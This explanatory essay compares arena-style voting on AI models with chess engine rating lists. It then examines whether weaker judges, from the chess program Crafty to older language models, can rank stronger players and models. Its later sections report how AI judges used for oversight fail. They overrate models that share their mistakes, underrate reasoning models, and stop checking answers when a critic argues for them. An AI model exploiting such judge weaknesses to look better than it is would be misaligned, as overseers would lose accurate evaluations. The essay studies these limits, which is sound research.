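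With two such groups, the winner can depend on each group's share of the votes, even if no reader changes their mind. Suppose experts choose the AI text 17% of the time and general readers choose it 60% of the time. The AI text then wins overall only if experts cast fewer than about 23% of the votes.

### Where taste is all there is

As with art and music juries, low agreement among people voting on AI-written poems, stories or jokes need not mean that they cannot tell good work from bad, because two careful readers can want different things. It is also unclear what it would mean for a system to surpass its raters if their enjoyment is the only standard. A user would learn more from separate rankings for groups with different tastes than from a single average.

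Code and medical diagnoses differ from art and music because two raters can agree about them and both be wrong. Readers' enjoyment could justify a novel's unusual ending, but people liking a faulty program doesn't make it correct.

Some influences on votes are plainly errors, even where taste is the only standard. A juror may sincerely prefer a dramatic pianist to a restrained one, but no juror would defend ranking a pianist higher for playing on Friday instead of Monday. Arena corrects for the same kind of error when it adjusts for raters who favor the answer on the left.

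## Chess engines: ratings decided by games and not by judges

Chess programs, or engines, have been far stronger than the best humans for years, and few people can explain why one top engine beats another. Measuring their strength doesn't require an explanation, because the rules determine who won each game. No rater's skill limits the measurement, and a beautiful move counts only if it helps to win.

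Testers stop many games early. *Mytcecexperience*, a blog about the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), reports in *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025) that only 19% of the games in that final ended in checkmate. Another 34% stopped when the position appeared in endgame tables, which give the perfect result for positions with few pieces, and 44% stopped under TCEC's own rule for drawn games. Next Chess Move, a site that tests new versions of the free engine Stockfish, ends a game early as a loss only if the losing engine has rated its own position as at least six pawns worse for three moves in a row. This rule relies on the losing engine's evaluation, so the other engine can't win early just by rating its own position highly.

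### How engine rating lists work

The volunteers of the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL) publish the best-known lists. They run engines against each other automatically and keep separate lists for different speeds and variants of chess. In *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (27th December)*, Banks gives the main speeds as 15 minutes for every 40 moves and, for blitz, two minutes per game plus one second per move. Some lists, such as Pohl's *UHO-Top15 Engines Ratinglist*, cover only the strongest engines. In Pohl's list, the top 15 engines and the latest Stockfish play 1,000 games against each opponent, for a total of 120,000 games.

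In *Real engine ELO* (De Billoëz, 2026), a forum discussion, the tester John Kominek explains that engine lists calculate ratings from all their games at once by maximum likelihood, as Arena does from votes. Each list measures relative strength within one pool of players, and no games link CCRL's blitz list to its slower one. Stockfish 17.1 was rated almost 3,800 on the blitz list and about 3,600 on the slower one, which doesn't mean that it plays better with less time. Kominek attributes the difference to engines making more mistakes at high speed, which gives the stronger engine more chances to win and widens the rating gaps.

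Human ratings form yet another pool. Regan estimates in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that the notable matches between humans and computers over 40 years total a few hundred games, and games between computers do not link engine ratings to the human scale. The Swedish group SSDF, which ran an early engine list, tried to align its ratings with human ones. In 2000 it lowered them all by 100 points because the top engines' ratings looked too high. Games have therefore not tested whether an engine rated 3,600 is 800 points stronger than a grandmaster rated 2,800, though the engine would certainly win.

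### Why a narrow gap can hide a lopsided record

Stronger players make fewer losing mistakes, so they draw more of their games. FIDE's *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025) puts the draw rate between humans at 22% when the players' average rating is 1,800 and 40% when it is 2,400. Engines draw even more often when they start from balanced positions. In *Ratings from all 169.033 FCP Tourney games* (2022), the forum member Modern Times quotes the engine developer Larry Kaufman on a test in which 88% of games were drawn. Kaufman expected the draw rate to reach the upper 90s with more processors and more time.

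Suppose engine A wins 10% of its games against engine B, draws 88% and loses 2%. If a draw counts as half a win, A scores 54%, a lead of only 28 Elo points. But A wins five times as often as it loses, so if the draws were excluded, its lead would be 280 points.

The draws also make the score steadier. Each game counts as 1, 0.5 or 0, and the variance of the results is their average squared distance from the mean score of 0.54:

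0.10 × 0.46² + 0.88 × 0.04² + 0.02 × 0.54² = 0.0284

If A scored the same 54% from wins and losses alone, the variance would be about 0.25, almost nine times as large. The formula used earlier for decisive votes becomes, for any kind of result,

n = 7.84 × variance / (score − 0.5)²

where 7.84 is the square of 2.8, for 95% confidence and 80% power.

| | 10% wins, 88% draws, 2% losses | 54% wins, 46% losses |
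| --- | --- | --- |
| Score | 54% | 54% |
| Lead in Elo points | 28 | 28 |
| Variance of one game's result | 0.028 | 0.25 |
| Games needed to detect the lead | 139 | 1,225 |

Draws and random votes compress rating gaps in the same proportion, but random votes add far more noise, so a compressed gap does not by itself mean that information has been lost. If it takes 100 decisive games to rank a close pair, it takes about 400 games in total when three quarters are draws, compared with 1,600 votes when three quarters are guesses.

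Draws still make a lead harder to detect. If they rose to 99% of games and A kept winning five times as often as it lost, its lead would shrink to about 2 points, and detecting it would take roughly 1,760 games. If every game were drawn, the results would contain no information about which engine is better.

Rating lists differ in how they treat draws. Some testers leave them out, a method that *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?* calls "WILO", for wins and losses. On one such list, Stockfish 13 had 1,157 wins, 46 losses and a rating of 4,098. CCRL has used BayesElo, a program that models draws. In *CCRL question re bayeselo*, Michel Van den Bergh objects that BayesElo's predicted draw rate depends only on the rating gap between two engines, although two strong engines draw more often than two weak ones with the same gap.

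### Unbalanced openings and paired games

Testers can also reduce draws by starting games from openings that favor one side. The engines play each opening twice, swapping colors, so neither benefits overall. If the advantage is too small, both games tend to end in draws, and if it is too large, the favored side wins both. Pohl selects positions in between, where the favored side is ahead by about one pawn and a small difference in skill can decide the result.

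The starting position can change a rating gap considerably. Kominek compared the ten highest-rated engines in his data with 12 rated about 160 points lower, using 324 starting positions that rearrange the pieces behind the pawns. The first group led by 245 points from one position, with 52% of games drawn, and by only 84 from another, with 81% drawn. These gaps are the extremes of 324 noisy estimates, so the true range is probably narrower. The normal starting position of chess was the third worst at separating the two groups. Imbalance between the two sides wasn't the only thing that widened the gap, because the position with the second-largest gap was almost level.

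Unbalanced openings create losses that have little to do with weakness, and testers deal with these by scoring each pair of games together. Next Chess Move played a September 2025 version of Stockfish against an older version in 20,000 games from unbalanced openings. The new version won 8,183, drew 9,557 and lost 2,260. The site also publishes results by pair, and combining the two sets of totals gives the full breakdown:

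| New version's result in the two games | Pairs |
| --- | --- |
| Two wins | 86 |
| A win and a draw | 6,068 |
| A win and a loss | 1,943 |
| Two draws | 1,591 |
| A draw and a loss | 307 |
| Two losses | 5 |

When the new version lost a game, it won the same opening with colors reversed 86% of the time. It won 3.6 games for every game it lost, but nearly 20 of these two-game pairs for every pair it lost. Its lead was 106 Elo points when each game was scored separately and 232 when each pair counted as one win, draw or loss.

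Pairing also makes the estimate more precise, because the effect of the opening largely cancels out within each pair. In these results the variance was 63% lower than if the two games of a pair had been unrelated, so the test needed 37% as many games for the same precision. The gain is small when openings are nearly balanced. In *Fixed nodes games and the pentanomial model* (2019), the tester Kai Laskos found reductions of 9% and 12% with two sets of such openings.

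Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* describes how the project applies this in Fishtest, the system in which volunteers' computers test proposed changes to the engine. Fishtest sorts pairs by their total score, which has five possible values from zero to two points, and it states the targets of its tests in normalized Elo. This unit measures a lead relative to the noise in the results:

normalized Elo = 347 × (score − 0.5) / standard deviation of one game's result

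The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, and with pairs it includes the cancellation between the two games. The factor of 347 makes normalized and ordinary Elo agree for close opponents who never draw. In the example with 88% draws, the lead of 28 ordinary points is 82 normalized points. The number of games needed is about 950,000 divided by the square of the normalized lead, whatever the draw rate or opening book. Ordinary Elo predicts the score of a match, whereas normalized Elo measures how easily a match can show which engine is better.

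Fishtest uses a sequential test, which compares two hypotheses after each batch of results and stops when the evidence clearly favors one, so the number of games is not fixed in advance. *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, a guide for engine developers, gives an example in which the hypotheses were gains of 0 and 5 points. After 4,186 games the test accepted the change, with an estimated gain of 14 points, give or take 8.

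### Draw shares and gaps at the top

The finals of TCEC show how far the choice of openings can push draws down. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* lists the results of every season's final that Stockfish won. These are some of the 100-game matches:

| Season | Stockfish's wins, draws and losses | Score | Lead in Elo points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
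| 11 (2018) | 20, 78, 2 | 59% | 63 |
| 16 (2019) | 14, 81, 5 | 54.5% | 31 |
| 21 (2021) | 19, 74, 7 | 56% | 42 |
| 25 (2023) | 27, 50, 23 | 52% | 14 |
| 27 (2024–25) | 35, 47, 18 | 58.5% | 60 |
| 29 (2026) | 41, 36, 23 | 59% | 63 |

Stronger play alone should have produced more draws, so the most likely reason for the fall in draws is that the organizers chose less balanced openings. The first and last matches in the table have the same score and rating gap, but Stockfish won ten times as often as it lost in 2018 and less than twice as often in 2026. The 2018 result is therefore more conclusive when counted game by game. Many of Stockfish's 23 losses in 2026 may have come from openings that it won with the other color. If so, counting by pairs of games would favor it more clearly.

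CCRL has kept balanced openings. Its organizer Graham Banks wrote in *Why is CCRL Outdated when it comes to Stockfish?* (2024) that top engines search so deeply that they struggle to beat each other, which produces many draws and compresses ratings. A newcomer that leads CCRL's slow list by a few points may therefore be more clearly superior than the gap suggests, but readers need its wins and losses to check.

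The Stockfish project now reports both an Elo gain and a ratio of game pairs won to game pairs lost for each release. Stockfish 16 gained up to 50 Elo points over its predecessor and won up to 12 times as many game pairs as it lost. Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 points and won four times as many pairs as it lost. Stockfish 19, the newest release, gained up to 44 points and won more than three times as many. The Elo gains are almost equal, but the pair ratio for Stockfish 16 is at least three times that of either later release. This comparison is rough because each "up to" figure is the best result from several tests.

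### Diminishing returns from deeper search

A chess engine plays better when it looks further ahead, but the rating gains shrink at greater depths. Regan describes experiments from around 1980 in which Ken Thompson played his machine Belle against itself at different search depths. Each additional ply (one move by one side) added about 200 rating points. A follow-up found smaller gains beyond seven plies.

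The pattern continues in modern engines. According to *Useful data*, a page of the Stockfish project's wiki, a 1% speedup gains the engine about 2.1 rating points when each side has 10 seconds plus 0.1 seconds per move, but only 1.4 points when each side has 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move. Kominek found that Stockfish 11 gained 45 points when it could examine 537 million positions per move instead of 268 million. About 75% of those games were draws.

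Gains may shrink because the extra search rarely finds a better move, or because it finds better moves but the weaker side can still draw. Kominek's data suggest that draws are part of the explanation. He had several Stockfish versions each play only against itself at high search budgets and tracked the ratings. Versions 10 and 11 rose past 4,000 without leveling off. Versions 12 to 15.1, which evaluate positions with a neural network, leveled off near 3,600, and Kominek traced this to starting positions from which they could always secure a draw.

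Taken at face value, those ratings put the old versions hundreds of points above the new ones. They also put Stockfish 10 above Stockfish 11, but in direct games at the same search budget, version 11 won 123, drew 475 and lost 50. The ratings were wrong because no games above a certain budget linked one version to another. Tang and colleagues constructed the same failure with uneven matching, and here it occurred even though the game results were perfectly reliable.

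### The rating of perfect play

Draws also limit how far any player can be rated above today's engines. If an engine could draw a share d of its games against every possible opponent, it would score at least d/2, so even a perfect player could score no more than 1 − d/2 against it.

| Share of games the engine can always draw | Largest possible lead over it |
| --- | --- |
| 20% | 382 points |
| 50% | 191 points |
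| 80% | 70 points |
| 95% | 17 points |

In University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), Regan considers it plausible that Stockfish 17 could score 25% against any opponent at a slow time control, provided it varied its moves a little so that nobody could prepare for its known errors. No player could then be rated more than about 200 points above it, which would put the ceiling in the 3,800s. Regan uses 3,500 to 4,000 as a reasonable range for perfect play. In *Truth from Zero* (2017), he had put the limit at 3,500 or 3,600. ChessBase's *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* reports Frederic Friedel's estimate of roughly 4,000.

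These estimates rest on an assumption that nobody can test, because no perfect player is available as an opponent. They also mix rating pools, although a rating in the 3800s means something different on a blitz list, a slow list and the human scale. The ceiling also depends on the starting positions. Stockfish could not count on a draw against perfect play from an opening that is already lost, so a perfect player could outrate it by more on a list built on unbalanced openings than on one built on the normal starting position.

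### Better against whom?

A verified result shows who won a game, but not who would win against different opponents. In *more on engine testing*, a forum thread from 2008, the developer of the engine Crafty reported two runs of 25,000 games each with the same version of his program. The ratings were 21 points apart, although each had a margin of error of 4 points. H. G. Muller, another developer, replied that the games could not have been independent. Even if they had been, he argued, the runs could only show that a program was "better at beating these particular 5 opponents" from the 40 starting positions used.

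Muller calculated that if an engine's expected score typically varies by 5 percentage points from one starting position to another, a sample of 40 positions leaves an uncertainty of about 0.8 percentage points in the average. That corresponds to a margin of error of 11 Elo points. More games from the same positions will not reduce this error, and the sample of opponents, at five, is even smaller.

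This matters for Stockfish because much of its testing pits one version against another. In the discussion with Kominek, Peter Berger complained that the latest Stockfish and its rival Leela Chess Zero don't always beat the much weaker Crafty. In his informal matches from the normal starting position, Crafty always got at least one draw in about ten games. One draw and nine losses would put the top engine 512 rating points ahead. Berger believes the engines would win these games if their developers tested them more often against weak opponents. Another possible explanation, based on Kominek's data, is that the normal starting position is unusually prone to draws, and we can't tell from Berger's games which explanation is right.

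### What carries over to AI arenas

Chess is good evidence that a ranking can keep working long after the systems in it have surpassed every human, and that narrow gaps at the top do not necessarily mean the ranking has stopped measuring capability. Both conclusions depend on each game having a verified result, and most questions people ask in an AI arena have no verified answer.

A drawn chess game gives each engine half a point, but a rater who cannot tell which of two medical answers is right may pick one anyway, giving a model a full win that it may not deserve. Raters can declare a tie instead, but this only helps when they know they are guessing. In the experiments of Wen and colleagues, the evaluators did not know, because the wrong answers had persuaded them. Their errors were also biased in one direction, which does not happen with chess results.

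The testers' remedies apply only partly to model arenas. An arena already gives both models the same request, just as two engines play the same opening. The equivalent of an unbalanced opening would be a request hard enough that strong models sometimes fail. But checkmate is equally easy to recognize after any opening, while answers to harder questions are usually harder to check. Harder requests could therefore widen the gap between two models while making it harder for raters to tell which answer is better. Programming tasks with automatic tests are closer to chess, as long as the tests catch the errors that matter.

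## Can a weaker judge rank stronger players and models?

Automatic tests cover only some of the tasks people give to AI systems. For the rest, someone has to judge the answers, and as systems improve, the judge is increasingly likely to be worse at the task than they are. A weaker judge's ranking can still have some value. A mediocre chess program has ranked world champions, and older language models have ranked newer ones, both with some success.

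### Is judging easier than doing?

The usual argument for trusting a weaker judge is that recognizing a good answer takes less skill than producing one, as with checking the solution to an equation.

Language models seem to fit this pattern. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested models on programming problems and abstract grid puzzles. Working alone, the models solved 60% to 74% of the tasks. When they only had to judge whether a proposed answer was correct, they were right 76% to 91% of the time. This advantage is smaller than it looks because the proposed answers came from the same models, so a checker that approved every answer would have been right about 60% to 74% of the time.

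Judging also draws on much of the same knowledge as doing. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) tested several AI judges and reported that all of them assessed other models' answers significantly better on questions they could answer correctly themselves.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much less accurately a model judges answers when it can't do the task itself. They planted errors in good answers and had a small model revise each answer twice, once with feedback about the error and once without. They kept only the cases where the revision with feedback fixed the error and the other didn't, so a good judge should always prefer the revision with feedback. A larger model preferred it 87.7% of the time for errors that the larger model could also fix unaided, and 72.2% of the time for errors that it could fix only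 with feedback. These rates correspond to Elo leads of about 340 and 166 points for the better revision, so on the Elo scale the judge's ability to tell the revisions apart roughly halved.

Errors that are hard to fix may also be hard to spot for other reasons, so this doesn't prove that inability to fix them caused the drop. But 72.2% is still far above chance, so the greater danger is that the judge's errors may affect some systems more than others.

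### When a judge's errors cancel

Guid and Bratko (2006) used the chess program Crafty to rank the world champions, many of whom had higher ratings than the program. They argued in *Computers choose* that Crafty's evaluations only had to be accurate on average, because small errors would cancel out over thousands of positions. Many readers were unconvinced, and Guid and Bratko replied with a short calculation, which ChessBase published alongside a critical review, Riis's *Computer analysis of world champions* (2006).

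Suppose a player finds the best move with probability p and the judge finds it with probability q. There are also n inferior moves, and anyone who errs is equally likely to choose any of them. The judge credits the player whenever the two choose the same move:

credit = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q) / n

Guid and Bratko give an example with three players who find the best move 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, and a judge who finds it 70% of the time. Each position has ten inferior moves. The judge estimates that the players find the best move 63.3%, 56.6% and 49.9% of the time. These estimates are all far too low, but they rank the players correctly, and the judge does not favor the third player even though the two are equally strong.

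The same formula implies that a weak judge still preserves the order as long as q is above 1/(n + 1), so the judge only has to do better than choosing moves at random.

| Judge finds the best move | Credit given to the three players | Positions per player needed to separate the top two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 90%, 80%, 70% | 196 |
| 70% | 63.3%, 56.6%, 49.9% | 835 |
| 20% | 18.8%, 17.6%, 16.4% | 16,200 |
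| 9.1% (random choice) | 9.1%, 9.1%, 9.1% | No number is enough |

The last column again assumes 95% confidence and 80% power. More data can make up for the judge's weakness, as it can for raters with low discrimination.

### When they do not

The calculation depends on Guid and Bratko's explicit assumption that the players and the judge make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that in a fifth of positions the best move is too deep for the judge, who prefers a more natural move. Player A often finds the deep move, while Player B usually plays the natural one. In the other positions the judge is always right and the players are equally good.

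| | Player A | Player B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finds the best move in ordinary positions | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Finds the best move in deep positions | 80% | 30% |
| Finds the best move overall | 90% | 80% |
| Credit from the judge | 78% | 88% |

This judge finds the best move in 80% of positions, more often than the judge in Guid and Bratko's example. But it ranks the players in the wrong order because it penalizes A for the moves that make A the better player.

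### Crafty and the world champions

Guid and Bratko used the chess program Crafty, rated about 2620, to analyze more than 37,000 positions from the title matches of 14 champions, from Wilhelm Steinitz to Vladimir Kramnik. Crafty searched 12 plies ahead in each position and estimated, in pawns, how much worse the champion's move was than its own choice. The champion with the lowest average loss ranked first.

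Guid and Bratko compared the mistakes of world chess champions, and José Raúl Capablanca, who held the title in the 1920s, came first. But he tended to reach simple positions, in which all players make fewer mistakes. When Guid and Bratko estimated how the champions would have done in equally complex positions, Kramnik came first.

Engines can evaluate the same position quite differently. *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*, a later article by Guid and Bratko, lists ten programs' evaluations of a position from a 1914 game. They range from +0.20 to −0.35 pawns, so the programs differed even on which side was ahead. If the ranking depended as much on the choice of judge as these evaluations do, it would change whenever Crafty searched less deeply or another engine took its place.

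Guid and Bratko ran the chess program Crafty at every depth from 2 to 12 plies. The ranks of Capablanca, Max Euwe and Steinitz stayed the same at every depth, even though a program that looks only two plies ahead plays far worse than one that looks 12 ahead. They also drew 100 random samples of 500 positions, and Capablanca had the best score in 95% of the combinations of sample and depth.

Next they used three stronger programs, Shredder, Rybka 2 and Rybka 3, to compare the same three champions with a control group of more than 20,000 positions played by the others. At every depth, all three programs ranked Capablanca first, followed by the control group, Euwe and Steinitz. The average losses varied considerably from one program to another, but the order stayed the same, as in the calculation.

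Finally, Guid and Bratko repeated the whole analysis with Rybka 3, one of the strongest engines of the time. For eight champions the order was nearly the same as Crafty's at almost all depths: Capablanca, Kramnik, then Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov, followed by Tigran Petrosian, Mikhail Botvinnik, Euwe and Steinitz. But Rybka 3 put Kasparov above Karpov, whom Crafty had ranked higher at every depth. Bobby Fischer also did significantly better under Rybka 3 than under Crafty.

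Guid, Perez and Bratko (2008) had already argued on statistical grounds that a stronger judge is unlikely to change the order of two players whose scores differ significantly, and these results support that claim. The claim is limited because it excludes players with similar scores, for whom a good judge is most needed. Capablanca and Steinitz were at opposite ends of the list, but Karpov and Kasparov had similar scores, and their order depended on the engine.

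### What the critics said

Søren Riis, a computer scientist and former competitive player, argued that the method measures only how closely a champion's style resembles Crafty's. Crafty itself would come first, since it always agrees with its own choices. Riis also expected Crafty to rank stronger engines in reverse order, because the stronger an engine is, the less it plays like Crafty. He did not test this, and Guid and Bratko's formula predicts the opposite if the engines' errors are independent. An experiment could settle whether strong engines mostly depart from Crafty where Crafty is wrong, or agree with it more often because both find good moves.

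Riis had better evidence that Crafty sometimes undervalues brilliant moves. In a game against Nigel Short in 2001, Kasparov moved a bishop to h6, which Riis calls crushing and possibly the only winning move. At a search depth of 12 plies, Crafty did not rank it among the best 20 moves and counted it as an error of more than two pawns. It also counted Fischer's rook capture against Bent Larsen as an error of 0.41 pawns, though the capture was the only clear way to win.

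Neither game came from a title match, so neither affected the ranking, but similar moves in a title match could have. With about 2,600 positions per champion, wrongly penalizing one move by two pawns adds only 0.0008 to the average loss. About 14 such errors would add 0.011, the difference between Kramnik and Veselin Topalov in their 2006 match. A few wrongly penalized moves could therefore decide a close comparison but not overturn a clear lead.

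Riis raised another objection that applies even to a perfect judge. In a theoretically drawn position, all moves that keep the draw are equally good against perfect play. Against a human, some are much better because they set problems that this opponent is likely to get wrong. A judge that compares moves with an engine's choices gives no credit for setting those problems.

Regan, Haworth and Di Fatta, in *Chess Performance Benchmarking*, took a middle position. They accepted that the champions at the extremes of the list seemed well established, but wrote that Crafty's ability to rank its superiors was "counterintuitive and needs to be justified". They also pointed out that the other ranks changed with search depth, so there was no reason to treat the order at 12 plies as final. Their conjecture about when such a ranking works can be written as

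spread of differences between player and judge = spread of player's errors + spread of judge's errors − 2 × covariance of the two

Covariance measures how much two sets of errors vary together. If the covariance between the judge's errors and each player's errors is zero, the judge's errors add the same amount to every player's result and cancel when players are compared. If a player tends to make the same errors as the judge, the covariance is positive and the player looks better than they are. This could happen if the judge were an engine tuned on that player's games.

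Regan and colleagues also describe a case where tournament results can be used to check the engine's ranking. Karpov shared first place with Mikhail Tal at a strong ten-player tournament in Montreal in 1979. When Regan compared the players' moves with Rybka 3's, Karpov had by far the lowest rate of agreement in the field, at 49.9%. The average in recent world championship games was 57.5%. The mismatch is due to the positions Karpov played and not to a weak judge, since Rybka 3 was strong. After allowing for how clear-cut the choices in those positions were, a model predicted 51.1% agreement for a player of championship standard, close to Karpov's actual rate.

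Later rankings used engines stronger than any champion. *Ranking chess players according to the quality of their moves* (Friedel, 2017) describes how Jean-Marc Alliot analyzed over two million positions from 26,000 games on a cluster of 640 processors, and estimated that Magnus Carlsen would have beaten Vasily Smyslov by 57 to 43. Using a stronger engine addresses the objection that the judge is too weak, but not Riis's point about drawn positions. Nobody can check the estimate with a match either, because Smyslov died in 2010.

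### Older models as judges of newer ones

With language models, researchers can compare the judge's ranking with verified outcomes. Once the best models answer nearly every question in a benchmark correctly, their scores no longer show which is better. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examines whether a judge can still tell from how the models solved the questions.

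The researchers divided each half-year's questions into an easy group, which the three best models of the previous half-year had all answered correctly, and a hard group, which contained the rest. The judge was one of the three best older models. It read two correct solutions to the same easy question, one from an older model and one from a newer model, and had to say which came from the more capable model. It read each pair in both orders. They measured the newer models' true capability on the hard questions, which the judge never saw.

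Comparisons between older models served to calibrate the judge. Because the researchers already knew how capable these models were, they could measure how one-sided the judge's votes became for a given difference in capability. This gave them an estimate of γ, the discrimination that votes alone cannot reveal. They could then convert votes into capability:

newer model's capability = older model's capability + log-odds that the newer model wins / γ

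For 16 models released in late 2025 and early 2026, this method was much more accurate than the alternatives.

| Method | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- |
| Assume that each new model equals the average older model | 1.37 |
| Judge scores one solution at a time | 1.01 |
| Numerical summary of the text's content | 1.01 |
| Length, hedging, tool use and similar features | 0.86 |
| Judge compares two solutions | 0.26 |

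The difference between a judge's results when it scores answers separately and when it compares them supports the idea that some errors cancel in a comparison. In one example, a judge read two solutions to a physics question separately and gave both 6 out of 10. When it saw them side by side, it preferred the stronger model's solution, whichever came first.

In all four subjects (science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity), the error showed no statistically significant trend as the gap between a new model and the best older model widened, whereas the other methods became less accurate. This is the most direct evidence that a judge can keep ranking models that have overtaken it.

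The headline comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because much of the first row's error came from ignoring general progress. By the study's estimates, the average coding model improved by about 1.2 units from the first half of 2025 to the second, and by another 1.0 by early 2026. A forecast that assumed further progress would have been harder to beat. The judges also made errors of about 0.4 units in coding, their best subject, while the eight coding models of early 2026 were only about 1.05 units apart from best to worst. That is accurate enough to tell a model near the top from one near the bottom, but not to reliably order models of similar ability. In science and mathematics, the improvement over the first row was not statistically significant.

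Adding comparisons helped less and less, because the judges' systematic biases often limited accuracy more than random error did. A panel of judges was hardly better than one well-chosen judge.

### What the judges noticed

The judges seem to have relied more on the models' reasoning and tool use than on their messages to the user. Hiding the reasoning raised the error from 0.18 to 0.62 in coding and from 0.27 to 0.94 in science. Hiding tool use raised it from 0.20 to 0.79 in cybersecurity. Hiding the messages made no significant difference in any subject. Arena voters mainly read the messages, so they may have less evidence than these judges did. But without the reasoning, the judges still beat the simple forecast for all six closed models tested on coding, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

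In the physics example, the judge correctly preferred the stronger model, but for a doubtful reason. The task was to find the possible energies of a simple quantum system. The weaker model recalled a standard result and applied it, while the stronger one derived the result in full. The judge rewarded the derivation and praised its rigor without checking whether it was correct. It missed an error in the derivation, which stated that two squared values add up to 1 when they add up to 2.

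A clue like this works as long as better models write fuller derivations. Using it differs from rewarding length, since a forecast from length and similar features did much worse than the judges. But as with any indirect sign of quality, its link to capability can change.

### When reasoning models arrived

The link did change in early 2025. Several developers released reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and these were far better at mathematics than their predecessors. The researchers tested how judges from late 2024 would have rated eight models released in the first half of 2025.

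| Models released in early 2025 | Mean squared error in mathematics |
| --- | --- |
| Three without reasoning | 0.24 |
| Five with reasoning | 6.20 |
| The same five, with their reasoning hidden | 3.37 |

The judges underrated all five reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units. That is enough to reverse the order of the reasoning models and the other three models, because the best reasoning model was less than 1.9 units above the worst of the other three in the study's overall estimates.

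The judges may have taken long, self-correcting reasoning as a sign of confusion. The last row suggests that this explains at most part of the error. Hiding the reasoning cut the error by almost half, but the reduction was not statistically significant, and the remaining error was still many times larger than for the ordinary models. The final solutions may also have looked different, or the judges' votes may have stopped reflecting capability in the way the calibration assumed.

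The size of the advance can't fully explain the error either, because the error did not rise in later periods as models moved further ahead of the judges. The reasoning models were better in a way that none of the older models used for calibration were.

### Judges that share a model's mistakes

A judge can also rank a weaker model above a stronger one if it shares the weaker model's mistakes, because it will mark those mistakes as correct.

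In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI judges give higher scores to models that make similar mistakes to their own. They used multiple-choice questions to measure how often each of nine judges made the same mistakes as each of 39 models, beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. The judges then graded the models' written answers to the same questions without an answer key. The more a model's mistakes resembled the judge's, the higher its score, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models also resemble accurate judges. After adjusting for the models' accuracy, the correlations were still 0.35 to 0.65.

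In one case, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on the multiple-choice version, Llama did better, with 51% correct to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

Guid and Bratko's formula shows how easily a judge can rank a weaker model above a stronger one. If a judge is right 70% of the time, and a model is right 51% of the time and makes the same mistake as the judge in 10% of the cases where both are wrong, the judge will score the model as right 37% of the time. A model that is right only 41% of the time will score 39% if it makes the same mistake as the judge in 60% of the cases where both are wrong.

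The smaller judges showed more of this bias, but a judge need not be weak to have it. Goel and colleagues also found that as models become more capable, their mistakes become more alike, so choosing a judge from another company may offer less protection than it once did.

### Help for a weak judge

A critic can help a weak judge by pointing out what it would miss. Elasky and colleagues paired five judges with stronger models. The stronger model proposed an answer and argued for it, and in half of the tests a second copy of that model acted as a critic, saying whether it agreed and why. In three of the five pairings, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers. This included a pairing with a large gap in ability. Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% of the grid puzzles alone, against 62.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro,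 but the critic raised Flash's score as a judge of Pro's answers by 14 points.

In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge largely stopped checking for itself. One judge, gpt-oss-20B, verified the answer in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. In all five pairings, the stronger model was much better at solving tasks than at checking answers, so that gap did not predict where a critic would help. With only five pairings, the conditions under which a critic helps remain a hypothesis.

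Another option is to have weaker models write the questions and let a computer mark the answers. Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown (2025), in *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval*, had models write short programs and ask one another what each program would output. Running the program gives the correct answer, so the model that wrote the question doesn't need to know it.

Over 50 rounds, questions written by four weaker models clearly separated two stronger models, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The order stayed the same when the stronger models also wrote questions. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because chance alone would put two models in the right order half the time. Question writers can also bias the results. When Gould and colleagues kept only the questions that their writers could usually answer, four of the five remaining models scored higher on their own questions than any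 other model did. The writers could also all share a blind spot that their questions would miss.

### Differences in degree and in kind

A weaker judge works best when stronger systems make the same kinds of good choices as weaker ones, only more often. The clues the judge has learned then still indicate quality, and its errors affect all candidates alike. Even a two-ply search could detect that Capablanca made fewer of the mistakes that Steinitz made. The coding models of early 2026 seem to have solved easy tasks in ways that judges from late 2025 could recognize as better.

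A weaker judge may misrank a system whose strengths are of a kind the judge can't recognize. The judges of Kasparov's bishop move and of the reasoning models' mathematics could not see what was good about them, and marked them down instead of guessing.

The distinction doesn't explain every failure. In mathematics, the AI judges also failed to beat the simple forecast in early 2024 and early 2026, when no comparable break occurred. The distinction is also easier to apply in hindsight, because in late 2024 the judges' record on older models would not have shown that they were about to underrate the next generation.

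Replacing the judge can fix the problem. The judges for late 2025 came from the early-2025 generation, which included reasoning models, and they beat the simple forecast again in mathematics. An arena can't replace its voters every six months, so the ranking of a new kind of model depends on how quickly voters learn to recognize what it does well.

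## Do arena votes still separate the strongest AI models?

The best models on Arena's text ranking now score very close together. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology site, shows the top ten within 26 points of one another in the last week of November 2026. With a gap of that size, the leader would win about 54 of every 100 decisive votes against the tenth-place model.

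| Rank | Model | Released | Rating | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | 1,527 ± 10 | 4,255 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 1,520 ± 5 | 28,856 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | November 2026 | 1,512 ± 8 | 5,611 |
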